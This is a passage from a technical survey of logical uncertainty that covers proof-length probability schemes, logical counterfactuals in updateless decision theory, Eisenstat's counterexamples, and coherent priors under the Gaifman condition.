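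PA can therefore refute 0 = 1 without being able to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. One could add a rule that infers s from "s has a PA proof", but the same question then arises for proofs in the enlarged system. Squark pointed out that repeating this step for each new system never ends the problem. A commenter asked about intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Squark thought Löb's theorem fails there but doubted that this would help. But the theorem does hold there, because another standard proof of it doesn't use that assumption.

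The problem matters for Squark's imagined AI program, Lucy, which takes an action only after proving that the action is good. Lucy may be able to replace itself with a more capable version that uses the same theory. To justify this, it needs to infer "its action will be good" from "the new version will have a proof that its action is good", for actions it can't predict in detail. Löb's theorem prevents Lucy from making this inference in general.

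V_V, another commenter, asked why Lucy couldn't assume that it is sane, as people do. Squark answered that Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from making this assumption about itself. V_V replied that the argument proves too much, because an agent that can't trust its future selves can't plan. Squark suggested letting Lucy act when it can prove that a whole sequence of actions is good. Lucy could then dodge a falling anvil that would interrupt its current plan, but it still couldn't reason that it should survive because it will do good things later.

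### Evidence about evidence

Squark's solution was to count a proof that s is probable as inconclusive evidence for s. An n-bit proof of "Pmin(s) ≥ p" imposes an energy of 2^(−n)(p − q)² on values of q below p, and none on higher values. An n-bit proof of "Pmax(s) ≤ p" imposes an energy of 2^(−n)(q − p)² on values of q above p, and none on lower values. Refuting "Pmin(s) < p" or "Pmax(s) > p" has the same effect as proving the corresponding bound.

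Suppose the only evidence about s is a 10-bit proof of "Pmin(s) ≥ 0.9". All values from 0.9 to 1 have zero energy, so they form the interval for s. If s also has a 13-bit refutation, the total energy for q below 0.9 is

(8(0.9 − q)² + q²) / 8,192,

and the minimum is at q = 0.8. A direct 10-bit proof of s would have given 8/9, or about 0.89.

Statements about Pmin(s) help to determine Pmin(s), and Gödel's self-reference technique allows the formula for Pmin to refer to itself in this way. The definition is not circular, because the energies depend only on which of those statements have proofs or refutations, not on which are true.

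Indirect evidence can have several layers. Let R be the statement "Pmin(s) ≥ 0.9". A proof of "Pmin(R) ≥ 0.5" is evidence of strength 0.5 for R, and therefore also evidence for s. It imposes half the energy on s that a proof of R would. If it replaces the 10-bit proof in the example and has the same length, the probability of s falls from 0.8 to 0.72. If it also supports claims further up the chain, its strength is multiplied by 0.9 at the next step.

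One commenter objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim need not be strong evidence for the claim. Squark replied that the strengths multiply, so each layer weakens the evidence. This reply holds only when there is opposing evidence. If the 0.5 is replaced with 0.01 and the refutation is removed, the energy is one hundredth of what a proof of R would impose, but it is still zero only when the probability of s is at least 0.9. A proof that R has a probability of at least 1% would then give s a probability of at least 90%, because scaling down a penalty doesn't move its minimum.

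An indirect proof can also make its own conclusion true. If the claim R, "Pmin(s) ≥ 0.9", has a proof and nothing counts against s, then that proof makes R true. So if PA could prove that nothing counts against s, it could prove "if R has a proof, then R". By Löb's theorem it would then prove R, whatever s was about. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents this, because PA would have to prove that s has no refutation, which it can't do if it is consistent.

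*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (qmaurmann, 2014) also starts from self-supporting claims, but uses a different system, due to Christiano and colleagues. The original aim was to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would help analyse sentences such as "this sentence is probably true".

Manfred raised a related worry that, in evidence logic, a proof of "Pmin(s) ≥ 1" might conflict with Löb's theorem. The conflict arises if one adds the principle "if Pmin(s) = 1, then s". Manfred accepted that the post didn't include this principle.

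Lucy was supposed to reason that its successor will act only on strong evidence that an action is good, so the claim "the action is good" will have a high probability, which is itself evidence for the claim. The step from strong evidence to high probability is doubtful even for the plain proof ratio, because a statement with a proof may have a low ratio if it also has a shorter refutation. Suppose PA could prove that every provable statement has a ratio above 1/2. The ratios of s and ¬s add up to 1 when ¬¬s counts as the same statement as s, so PA could then prove that s and ¬s never both have proofs. This would prove PA's own consistency, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. Squark called the analysis of Lucy "very sketchy" and gave no argument that indirect evidence solves this problem.

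### Averaging over whole assignments

Evidence logic finds the best q for each statement separately, so nothing forces the results to fit together. *Logical thermodynamics* compares whole assignments instead. An assignment p gives every statement a number from 0 to 1. It gives 1 to any statement that is true by elementary logic alone, such as "φ or not φ", and it satisfies p(¬φ) = 1 − p(φ) and

p(φ) = p(φ ∧ ψ) + p(φ ∧ ¬ψ),

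where ∧ means "and". Theorems of arithmetic don't automatically get 1. The energy E(p) measures how badly the assignment fits the evidence, and longer evidence again contributes less. The final probability is a weighted average over all these assignments:

P(φ) = ∫ e^(−E(p)/T) p(φ) dp / ∫ e^(−E(p)/T) dp.

The weights come from statistical physics, where the probability that a system at temperature T is in a given state falls exponentially with the state's energy. Here T controls how much a poor fit counts against an assignment. Every assignment in the average satisfies the addition rule, and averaging preserves sums, so P also satisfies the rule at any temperature.

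The simplest case has one statement φ whose only evidence is a proof of n bits, so an assignment is a single number q. If E keeps the penalty from evidence logic and all values of q start with equal weight, each value then has weight e^(−2^(−n)(1 − q)²/T). The table gives the average q for T = 2^(−20), or about a millionth.

| Length of the proof | P(φ) |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 98% |
| 15 bits | 90% |
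| 20 bits | 58% |
| 25 bits | 50.3% |
| 30 bits | 50.01% |

The temperature T sets a soft limit on proof length, about 20 bits here. For a much longer proof, 2^(−n)/T is so small that all values of q get nearly the same weight, and their average is about 1/2. Halving T raises the limit by one bit. As T approaches zero, only the assignments with the lowest energy count, and P becomes their average. The proof in the example would then give φ a probability of 1, however long the proof was.

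The addition rule can also produce values other than 1/2. PA has a short proof that exactly one of the ten statements "the 10^100th digit of π is d" is true, but the known proofs that identify the true one are immensely long. If we consider only these ten statements and their logical combinations, and T is far below the weight of the short proof and far above the weight of the long ones, each digit gets a probability of almost exactly 1/10. This value comes from a relevant theorem, unlike the 1/10 that explosion produced in an inconsistent theory.

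One commenter thought P shouldn't return a number the agent has no time to compute. Squark answered that at temperatures above zero, an agent that needs only limited precision should be able to ignore long evidence. A statement with only long evidence would then probably have a probability close to 1/2, unless it breaks down into simpler statements. But many long texts can matter together even when each has little effect. Under an efficient code, all texts longer than N bits have a combined weight of about 1/N. At T = 2^(−20), the agent would have to check every text of up to about 100 million bits to get the weight of the remaining texts below 1% of the temperature. Squark hoped the random sampling methods physicists use for similar averages would make the calculation practical.

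### What remained unproved

Squark described the construction as a sketch and listed three things still to show. The first was that the average exists, since there are infinitely many statements and the integral has infinitely many dimensions. Squark suspected that one could calculate the average for a finite set of statements and then let the set grow.

However, the result can depend heavily on the set. In the table, a 10-bit proof gives φ a probability of 98%. Suppose the set also includes nine unrelated statements and all the logical combinations of the ten, with the proof of φ still the only evidence. An assignment then divides a total probability of 1 among 2^10 combinations of true and false. If all such divisions start with equal weight, P(φ) falls to about 66%. With nineteen unrelated statements, it falls to 50.02%. This happens because most ways of dividing the probability among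 many combinations put about half of it on those where φ is true, and the proof is too weak to outweigh this. If the total energy stays bounded as the set grows, P(φ) tends to 1/2 at every temperature above zero. Starting from unequal weights might avoid this, but choosing those weights amounts to choosing a prior.

The second open point was whether P is coherent at T = 0 when the theory is consistent. P is coherent for direct evidence and a finite set of statements. Some assignment gives 1 to every theorem in the set and so has zero energy, and only assignments of this kind enter the average. Extending this result to indirect evidence requires first showing that such evidence never lowers a theorem's value below 1.

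The third was whether the system solves the trust problem for what Squark called tiling agents. Demski's *Understanding Trust* says that properties "tile" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. Squark offered no formal result of this kind for either system.

Squark later took a different approach under the name Kosoy. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) leaves proofs out of the definition and considers questions drawn at random from a known distribution, such as whether a seven-digit number is prime. An algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially gives each question a probability q. It is optimal if no other such algorithm has an appreciably lower average squared error. The squared error is the same penalty as in evidence logic, (1 − q)² if the answer is yes and q² if it is no, but it is averaged over questions instead of texts.

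Kosoy proved much more about these estimators than Squark had about the earlier systems. Under suitable conditions, adding the optimal estimates for two mutually exclusive properties gives an optimal estimate of the probability that one of them holds, and the estimates match the actual frequencies. If a program can efficiently generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers, an optimal estimator exists that needs no outside information beyond what the program uses. This estimator tests short programs on a sample of the questions and uses the one with the smallest error.

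The approach doesn't cover a single conjecture such as Goldbach's, which isn't a random draw from a distribution. Kosoy doubted that such claims have meaningful probabilities, using the example "there are no odd perfect numbers" (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). A bet on whether a seven-digit number is prime can be settled by a known deadline, because someone can test the number. If no odd perfect number exists, no search will ever confirm that. A proof would settle a bet on the claim only for people who are certain that the theory behind the proof is consistent, and nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists.

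## Using proof length to reason from false suppositions

The idea of weighing proofs by length grew out of a decision problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once you have seen tails, you gain nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while refusing is worth nothing.

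Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows that policy whatever it observes.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it were even.

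An agent that can calculate the digit may see no reason to pay, but *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that it should. Suppose the agent's maker can't calculate the digit and has to decide in advance whether the agent will pay. The maker is in effect deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At a probability of 1/2 this is an excellent bet, so the maker writes an agent that pays. If the digit is even, the agent later hands over $100 because of a fact that is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The problem with an agent that would refuse to pay is that it would write a successor that pays if it had to write one before knowing the digit.

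However, the agent shouldn't always ignore the digit. If someone offers it an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and take the winning side.

One commenter doubted that the argument for paying carries over from coins to digits. An updateless agent learns which of the possible worlds it is in when it sees a coin land, but when it calculates a digit it learns which worlds were possible. The commenter tentatively answered that the agent should not pay.

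Omega's task is also unclear. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even, but there is no possible world where it is even. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that Omega could edit the agent's program, replacing the part that calculates whether the digit is odd with the answer "no", and then run it. In the comments, Dai asked how this would work for the supposition that 0 is odd, and concluded that the answer depends on the details of Omega's own program. The difficulty disappears if Omega only has to predict what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, since Omega can run the agent on that input.

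The comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* contain an early version of the proof-length rule. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega should conclude that the agent would have paid. The first proof might need only the agent's program, while the second might require calculating the digit, finding that it is odd and then using explosion. Another commenter asked what would happen if the digit had such a short proof that the agent couldn't arrange for a shorter one about itself. The reply was that a digit may work as a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

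### Proofs about actions the agent doesn't take

Agents that choose by searching for proofs have problems with false suppositions even without Omega. In Slepnev's version of UDT, the agent is a program A that returns an action, and its environment is a program U that returns a payoff. For each action a, A searches for a PA proof of a statement of the form "A() = a → U() = u", where the arrow means "if … then". It then takes the action with the highest payoff u. But a false premise implies anything, so if PA proves that A doesn't take some action, it also proves such a statement for that action with every possible payoff.

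Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes how this can cost an agent money. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows that its search would reach a proof of "if I take $10, I get $0" before any better proof about the $10. Suppose PA proved that the agent takes the $5. Then PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and therefore that if it takes the $10, it gets $0. The agent would find this proof, compare $5 with $0 and take the $5. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5, and the agent does take the $5 instead of the $10.

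*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such spurious proofs were a problem for UDT, and constructs a case where someone else hands the agent a valid but misleading proof. Vladimir Nesov's solution was to make the agent look first for proofs that it won't take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because finding it would make its conclusion false. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, only this strategy or an equivalent one guarantees the best payoff. The strategy works by making the agent unable to predict itself, which Benson-Tilsen found unappealing.

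*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests using proof length instead. The natural proof that taking the $10 yields $10 requires reasoning only about U. A spurious proof typically involves simulating the whole agent to show that it doesn't take the $10, then using that fact to derive something absurd. The simulation should make the spurious proof much longer.

### Two failed attempts and UDT1.5

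The workshop participants tried two other approaches before weighing proofs. They first randomly constructed theories without short contradictions, adapting Fallenstein and Christiano's method for consistent theories. Because the construction could get stuck, as explained earlier, they considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but a statement's probability might then have oscillated forever.

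The second attempt gave every complete theory, one that contains every statement or its negation, a quality between 0 and 1. This was the chance that the theory would pass a randomly chosen local test of consistency. Consistent theories pass every test, so their quality is 1. A statement's quality was that of the best theory containing it. Statement A counterfactually implied statement B if "A and B" had the same quality as A, meaning that the least inconsistent theory containing A also contained B.

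The definition fails for PA itself. PA is consistent both with Con(PA) and with its negation, so all three have quality 1. PA therefore counterfactually implies that it is consistent and also that it isn't.

A rule for breaking such ties would give each supposition a single best world, but that world might still be the wrong one. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* proves that any method that always picks the best world is equivalent to one in which changes spread through a loop-free network of causes. Neither kind of method can be correct if two suppositions would each make the other true but lead to different worlds. The post leaves open whether any such pair exists.

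The third attempt drew proofs at random, an idea that later developed into the proof ratio. It treats each valid proof of "X → Y" as an arrow from X to Y. The probability of payoff u given action a is the chance that a random arrow ends at "U() = u", given that it starts at "A() = a" and ends at some payoff. If PA is sound, the action the agent actually takes leads to its true payoff with probability 1.

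Suppose the agent leaves the $10 behind, the natural proof that taking it yields $10 has 1,000 bits, and the shortest proof of any other payoff has 1,000,000 bits. If we count only the shortest proofs, the $10 payoff has a probability of almost exactly 1.

To represent the maker's uncertainty about a digit, cousin_it applied the same method to several theories at once, such as PA plus "the digit is even" and PA plus "the digit is odd". One of these two theories is inconsistent, but the arrows still have well-defined probabilities in it.

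An agent that gave both theories equal weight would handle counterfactual mugging well, but it would also accept an ordinary bet on the digit instead of calculating it. cousin_it therefore borrowed an idea from Dai's UDT2 proposal, in which the agent chooses which program to run next instead of which action to take. The resulting algorithm, UDT1.5, looks for the program B with the highest expected payoff, runs it and returns its answer. The table gives the payoffs of some simple programs, including a $1 bet at even odds.

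| Program | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging: pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary bet: bet on even | $1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Ordinary bet: calculate, then bet | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The last program wins in both theories because each theory has a short proof that betting on the calculated answer wins, whatever the answer is. In the mugging, a program that calculates the digit and refuses when it is even does no better than one that refuses outright, because Omega predicts the refusal.

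cousin_it claimed only that UDT1.5 works with a suitable prior over theories, and equal weights may not be suitable. The definition draws a random proof from a random theory and keeps it only if it is about the payoff of B. A theory in which such proofs are shorter therefore has more influence on the result. Suppose the proof that paying yields −$100 in the even theory is ten bits shorter than the proof that it yields $10,000 in the odd one, which has to go through Omega's prediction. The even theory then counts 1,024 times as much, the expected payoff is about −$90, and the agent refuses to pay. A difference of seven bits would be enough. Calculating an expected payoff within each theory first, and only then averaging over theories, would avoid this.

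In both cases, the 50% probability for the digit comes from the weights of the theories, which the designer has to choose. Proof lengths only determine what would follow if a supposition were true.

### A conjecture and its counterexample

In May 2015, after another MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant stated the general idea as a conjecture: if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would have been the case had φ been true. Garrabrant did not specify how much shorter the proof must be or which proof system to use, and had no definition of a correct counterfactual, only people's intuitions about examples. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so a counterfactual may be correct without having a short proof. The workshop participants had expected to refute the conjecture easily, and called it the "Trolljecture" when they failed.

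Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in a simplified form. It involves two programs:

- U pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.
- A takes action 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". Otherwise it takes action 2.

Nobody could run these programs as written, since no general method can confirm that a statement has no proof, but PA can still prove things about them. A takes action 2 and gets 5. If PA proved the implication, A would take action 1, and PA could prove that it does. PA would then prove that the payoff is 10 and therefore that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Since PA is consistent, it seems clear that action 1 would have yielded 10.

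However, PA proves that action 1 leads to a payoff of 0:

1. Suppose that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.
2. Action 1 pays 0 if PA is inconsistent, so PA must be consistent.
3. A takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
4. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
5. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0". This means that adding the supposition in step 1 to PA creates no contradiction.
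6. So PA with that supposition as an extra axiom proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent.
7. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which amounts to proving "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

PA has no proof of the opposite implication, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0". PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, and this theory proves that PA proves everything, so that A's search succeeds, A takes action 1 and the payoff is 0. Only "A() = 1 → U() = 0" has a proof, so by the conjecture the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. For the same reason, PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had chosen differently.

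PA doesn't settle its own consistency, but that doesn't justify this verdict. If it means the supposed action could settle the question, that is a reason to be unsure whether the payoff is 10 or 0, and the conjecture allows no uncertainty.

Eisenstat thinks the mistake is in step 3. The agent takes action 1 because the search succeeds, and the proof reasons backwards from the action to the search's success. That is valid logic, but people don't usually think this way about what would have happened. In causal models, supposing that someone acted differently means cutting the links between the action and its causes and following only its effects. The example shows that logic still lacked a good equivalent.

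*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also covers the case where the misleading implication and its opposite both have proofs. Suppose A searches only for proofs of length up to n. PA can then prove the opposite implication, "A() = 1 → U() = 10", by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. This proof must be longer than n, since otherwise A would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to log n.

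The example also undermines the random-arrow method from 2013. With PA as the only theory, every arrow from "A() = 1" to a payoff ends at 0, so the method gives the wrong payoff a probability of 1. With the limited search, the probability is practically 1 if n is large. The notes relied on spurious proofs being long because such proofs simulate the agent, but the spurious proof in this example uses Gödel's theorem without simulating anything.

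### Comparing lengths directly

After a later workshop, LaVictoire proposed a revised rule in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, based on discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. Let S be a set of axioms that includes the supposition, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The value of φ is

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

This resembles the proof ratio but compares the lengths themselves instead of weights that halve with each additional bit of proof length. If φ has a proof of 10 steps and ¬φ has a proof of 30, φ gets probability 3/4.

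The change helps with claims that can be derived only by explosion. For the earlier example of a 70-bit proof and a 73-bit refutation, LaVictoire's formula gives a probability of 73/143 (51%) instead of 8/9 (89%).

Weighing proofs against refutations by length also prevents extreme values when there is a short contradiction. If the shortest contradiction has N steps, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). With a contradiction of 98 steps, no value can be above 99% or below 1%. LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long, but hardly anything about what it would be like if 1 + 1 were 3. The rule doesn't fit every case, though. Mathematicians reasoned mostly sensibly in naive set theory before Russell found its contradiction, even though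 that contradiction is short.

To deal with Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire added Con(PA) to the axioms along with the supposition A() = 1. Together with PA these are inconsistent, because Con(PA) implies that A takes action 2. But they give a very short proof that the payoff is 10: A takes action 1, PA is consistent, and U() = 10 in that case. A proof that the payoff is 0 must use Gödel's theorem to derive the contradiction. So the value of "U() = 10" should be close to 1 and that of "U() = 0" close to 0.

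A commenter noted that this depends on which facts count as axioms. Mathematicians often add important theorems to their starting points to save time. If Gödel's theorem were among them, the contradiction would be much easier to reach.

LaVictoire's revived conjecture was that this works in general for agents and environments defined, like A and U, by what is provable. The axioms would be the supposition, PA, and enough consistency claims (that PA is consistent, that PA with this claim is consistent, and so on). The correct payoffs would be those with high values.

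The values nearly obey the addition rule, ν(φ and ψ) + ν(φ and ¬ψ) = ν(φ), if φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than the contradiction. Otherwise the sum can be far from ν(φ). Suppose the shortest contradiction has 600 steps, φ has a proof of 300, and an unrelated statement θ has a proof of 200. If the negations can be proved only through the contradiction, ν(φ) is about 600/900, or 67%. Let ψ be "φ and θ", which takes about 500 steps to prove. Then "φ and ψ" gets about 600/1,100, or 55%, and "φ and ¬ψ" gets at least 200/800, or 25%. The sum is about 80% instead of 67%.

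Two different payoffs can both look correct only to a limited extent. If "U() = 10" and "U() = 0" both have proofs, the two proofs together form a contradiction, so the longer one must be at least about N/2 steps. The statement it proves therefore has a value of at most about N / (N + N/2), or 2/3.

The revived conjecture also failed. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports a second counterexample by Eisenstat, to a version that adds the soundness of PA as an axiom instead of its consistency. The counterexample starts with an arithmetical statement X that is unrelated to the agent and has no proof or refutation shorter than some length L, even with the extra axiom.

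- U pays 5 for action b. For action a it pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.
- A takes action a if PA has a short proof of "A() = a → U() = 10". Otherwise it takes action b.

A takes action b and receives 5. What it would have received for action a should depend on X. But if we suppose that A takes action a, its search must have found a proof of "A() = a → U() = 10". PA is sound, so the payoff is 10. This argument takes a few lines and works equally well when X is false. A short proof that the payoff is 0 would yield a short refutation of X from the same assumptions, which shouldn't exist because X is unrelated to the agent. The rule therefore favours 10 even when the correct answer is 0.

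Here too the inference runs from the action back to its mathematical cause. One commenter thought a theory of counterfactuals might need some reasoning of this kind. If an agent supposes that it acts a certain way, it should probably infer that a closely related program does the same. Replacing every copy of the agent's code with the supposed action wouldn't achieve this, because the related program might be written differently yet depend on the same mathematical fact, so the commenter still considered the conjecture the best available candidate.

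### Lengths of disproofs

A further construction, from December 2019, measures how quickly a statement conflicts with the supposition. One reason to avoid ordinary conditional probability is that it divides by the probability of the supposition. As a reasoner becomes sure the supposition is false, that probability approaches zero and tiny errors have large effects.

Let S again be the axioms together with the supposition. The simplest version gives φ the value

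(length of the shortest contradiction from S and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from S alone).

Suppose S leads to a contradiction in 1,000 steps. If adding φ as an axiom shortens the derivation to 50 steps, the value of φ is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If adding φ doesn't shorten it, the value is 1. When S is consistent and refutes φ, the denominator is infinite and the value is 0, as it should be.

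But the values of φ and ¬φ may not add up to 1. If φ is unrelated to the contradiction in S, neither φ nor ¬φ makes it easier to reach, so each has a value of 1 and their sum is 2. And if S is consistent and φ is independent of it, the formula gives infinity divided by infinity.

The remedy was to treat the ratio as an upper limit and to accept any assignment V of values between 0 and 1 that meets five conditions:

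- V(φ) is no greater than the ratio of lengths.
- Statements that elementary logic makes equivalent, given S, have the same value.
- V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
- V(S) = 1.
- V(φ or ψ) is at most V(φ) + V(ψ).

The denominator also changes slightly, to the shortest contradiction from S and one extra axiom that follows from S by elementary logic. Without this change, the limits on two statements that elementary logic shows to be opposites could add up to less than 1.

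The last condition, subadditivity, reflects how disproofs combine. Separate disproofs of φ and ψ can be joined to disprove "φ or ψ" case by case, so the combined disproof need not be longer than the two together. It can be shorter if one argument rules out both. The first four conditions can hold together, but nobody showed that an assignment meeting all five always exists.

The conditions also leave a great deal undecided. If PA is given the false axiom about the 12,100,000,000,000th digit of π, and neither Goldbach's conjecture nor its negation makes the contradiction easier to reach, then both have an upper limit of about 1. The limits therefore allow the conjecture almost any value.

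The values also don't have to be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every statement of the form "one of these events happens" that lists one, two or three of them has a value of 1/2. A statement and its negation then add up to 1, and subadditivity holds because two halves add up to 1. But each event appears in three of the four possible lists of three events, so the probabilities of those four statements must add up to 3, while their values add up to 2.

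The construction uses these values to settle bets in a variant of logical induction, so a ticket on a statement pays the statement's value instead of $1 or nothing. If the market set its prices by any probability distribution, a trader could sell one ticket on each of the four statements for a total of $3 and pay out only $2. The market can avoid this loss only if its prices also break the addition rule.

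These values do no better than LaVictoire's in Eisenstat's second example if the supposition there does not itself have a short contradiction. Supposing that A takes action a gives a short proof that the payoff is 10, so adding "the payoff is not 10" soon produces a contradiction. "The payoff is not 10" must therefore have a value close to 0, and "the payoff is 10" gets a value close to 1 even if X is false.

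## Coherent priors, which weight theories and sentences instead of proofs

The proof ratio is undefined for an independent statement such as Con(PA), because there are no proofs or refutations to weigh. A coherent prior can give such a statement an ordinary probability because it spreads its weight over the different ways of completing the theory, regardless of the lengths of proofs.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives two rules of coherence. Every theorem of a theory T has probability 1, and P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true. The other familiar laws follow from these. Since "φ or ¬φ" is a theorem and its two halves exclude each other, P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) is at most 1 and P(φ) is at most P(ψ). A coherent prior therefore can't do what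 Fox's rule did and make "φ or ψ" less probable than φ.

### A distribution over complete theories

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent prior is equivalent to a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of T. These are the consistent theories that include T and contain, for every statement, either the statement or its negation.

To see why, list all statements in some order and start with a total weight of 1. The first statement splits the weight into P(φ₁) for the branch where it is true and P(¬φ₁) for the branch where it is false. The second splits each branch again, giving weights P(φ₁ and φ₂), P(φ₁ and ¬φ₂) and so on. A branch that contradicts T gets weight 0. An infinite path settles every statement, and P(φ) is the total weight of the paths on which φ is true. Each complete theory has a model, so the weights can also be attached to models. Mercier,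 Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) do this in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, treating two models as the same if they make the same statements true.

The three mutually exclusive statements about the consistency of PA that defeated Fox's rule cause no difficulty for a coherent prior, which only has to give them probabilities that add up to 1. It might give 1% to "PA is inconsistent", 1% to "PA is consistent, but PA with Con(PA) is not" and 98% to "PA with Con(PA) is consistent", or it might give each a third.

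An inconsistent theory has no coherent prior. It proves both 0 = 1 and its negation, so each must have probability 1, but the two probabilities must also add up to 1. Every branch eventually contradicts the theory, so none are left to carry the weight. PA with a false axiom about the 12,100,000,000,000th digit of π therefore has no coherent prior, even if nobody ever finds the contradiction. The proof ratio, by contrast, gives every statement a value in such a theory.

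### Universal claims and the Gaifman condition

Coherence ties a universal claim only loosely to its instances. The Gaifman condition, from the same 1964 paper, ties them tightly:

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(at least one of 0, 1, …, n has F).

Equivalently, the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probability that 0, 1, …, n all have it.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted this condition so that an automated reasoner could learn general laws from examples. Suppose the prior probability that all swans are white is 10%. After n white swans, Bayes' theorem gives

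P(all are white | the first n are white) = 0.1 / P(the first n are white).

Under the Gaifman condition the denominator falls towards 0.1, so confidence in the law rises towards 100%. If the denominator levelled off at 0.2 instead, confidence would never exceed 50%, however many white swans turned up. The remaining probability would belong to models in which some swan is black but isn't on the list.

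The law must also start with a positive probability, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore add a second condition, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, which requires positive probability for every sentence that holds in some "separating" model. Roughly, a model is separating if the language can name an example of whatever exists in it. A theorem in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* states that a prior can learn every universal law that has such a model if and only if the prior meets both conditions.

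We can show that such priors exist by listing all the sentences that have a separating model, choosing one such model for each, and giving the i-th model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. This is not a usable method, because no general procedure can determine which sentences belong on the list.

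In pure arithmetic, the Gaifman condition leaves no uncertainty. Take any coherent prior over PA that meets it. (The argument assumes, as usual, that what PA proves about particular numbers is true.)

1. PA settles every claim that a finite calculation can check, such as "20 is the sum of two primes". These claims have probability 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false.
2. Let F be a property of this checkable kind. If some number k has F, then "at least one of 0, 1, …, n has F" has probability 1 once n reaches k, so the limit is 1. If no number has F, the probability is 0 for every n, and so is the limit.
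3. "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so its probability also matches its truth.
4. The claims covered by steps 2 and 3 can now take the place of the checkable ones, and the same argument covers claims with one more layer of "some" or "every". Any sentence of arithmetic has finitely many layers, so finitely many rounds reach it.

Goldbach's conjecture therefore gets probability 1 if it is true, even if PA can't prove it. Con(PA) also gets probability 1, because PA can prove that any particular text isn't a proof of 0 = 1. The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes differing by 2 needs another round, because it means that for every number there is such a pair above it.

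Mercier and colleagues prove this collapse and combine it with a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, which states that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. They conclude that no formula can define a prior that meets the Gaifman condition, so no program can calculate one or even approach its values in the limit.

The condition still makes sense for predicates outside arithmetic, such as "the n-th swan is white". Gaifman and Marc Snir used such predicates in 1982. They gave all arithmetical truths probability 1 and called a prior definable if its values for simple empirical sentences were definable. Mercier and colleagues object that those sentences contain hardly any arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of having a rich language.

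The Gaifman condition also conflicts with the attractive principle that whatever hasn't been refuted should keep some probability. The negation of Con(PA) is consistent with PA, so the principle gives it a positive probability, while the Gaifman condition gives it 0. Models of PA in which this negation holds contain elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of those elements satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1. Hutter and colleagues limited their second condition to separating models because of this kind of conflict.

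### Demski's random theories

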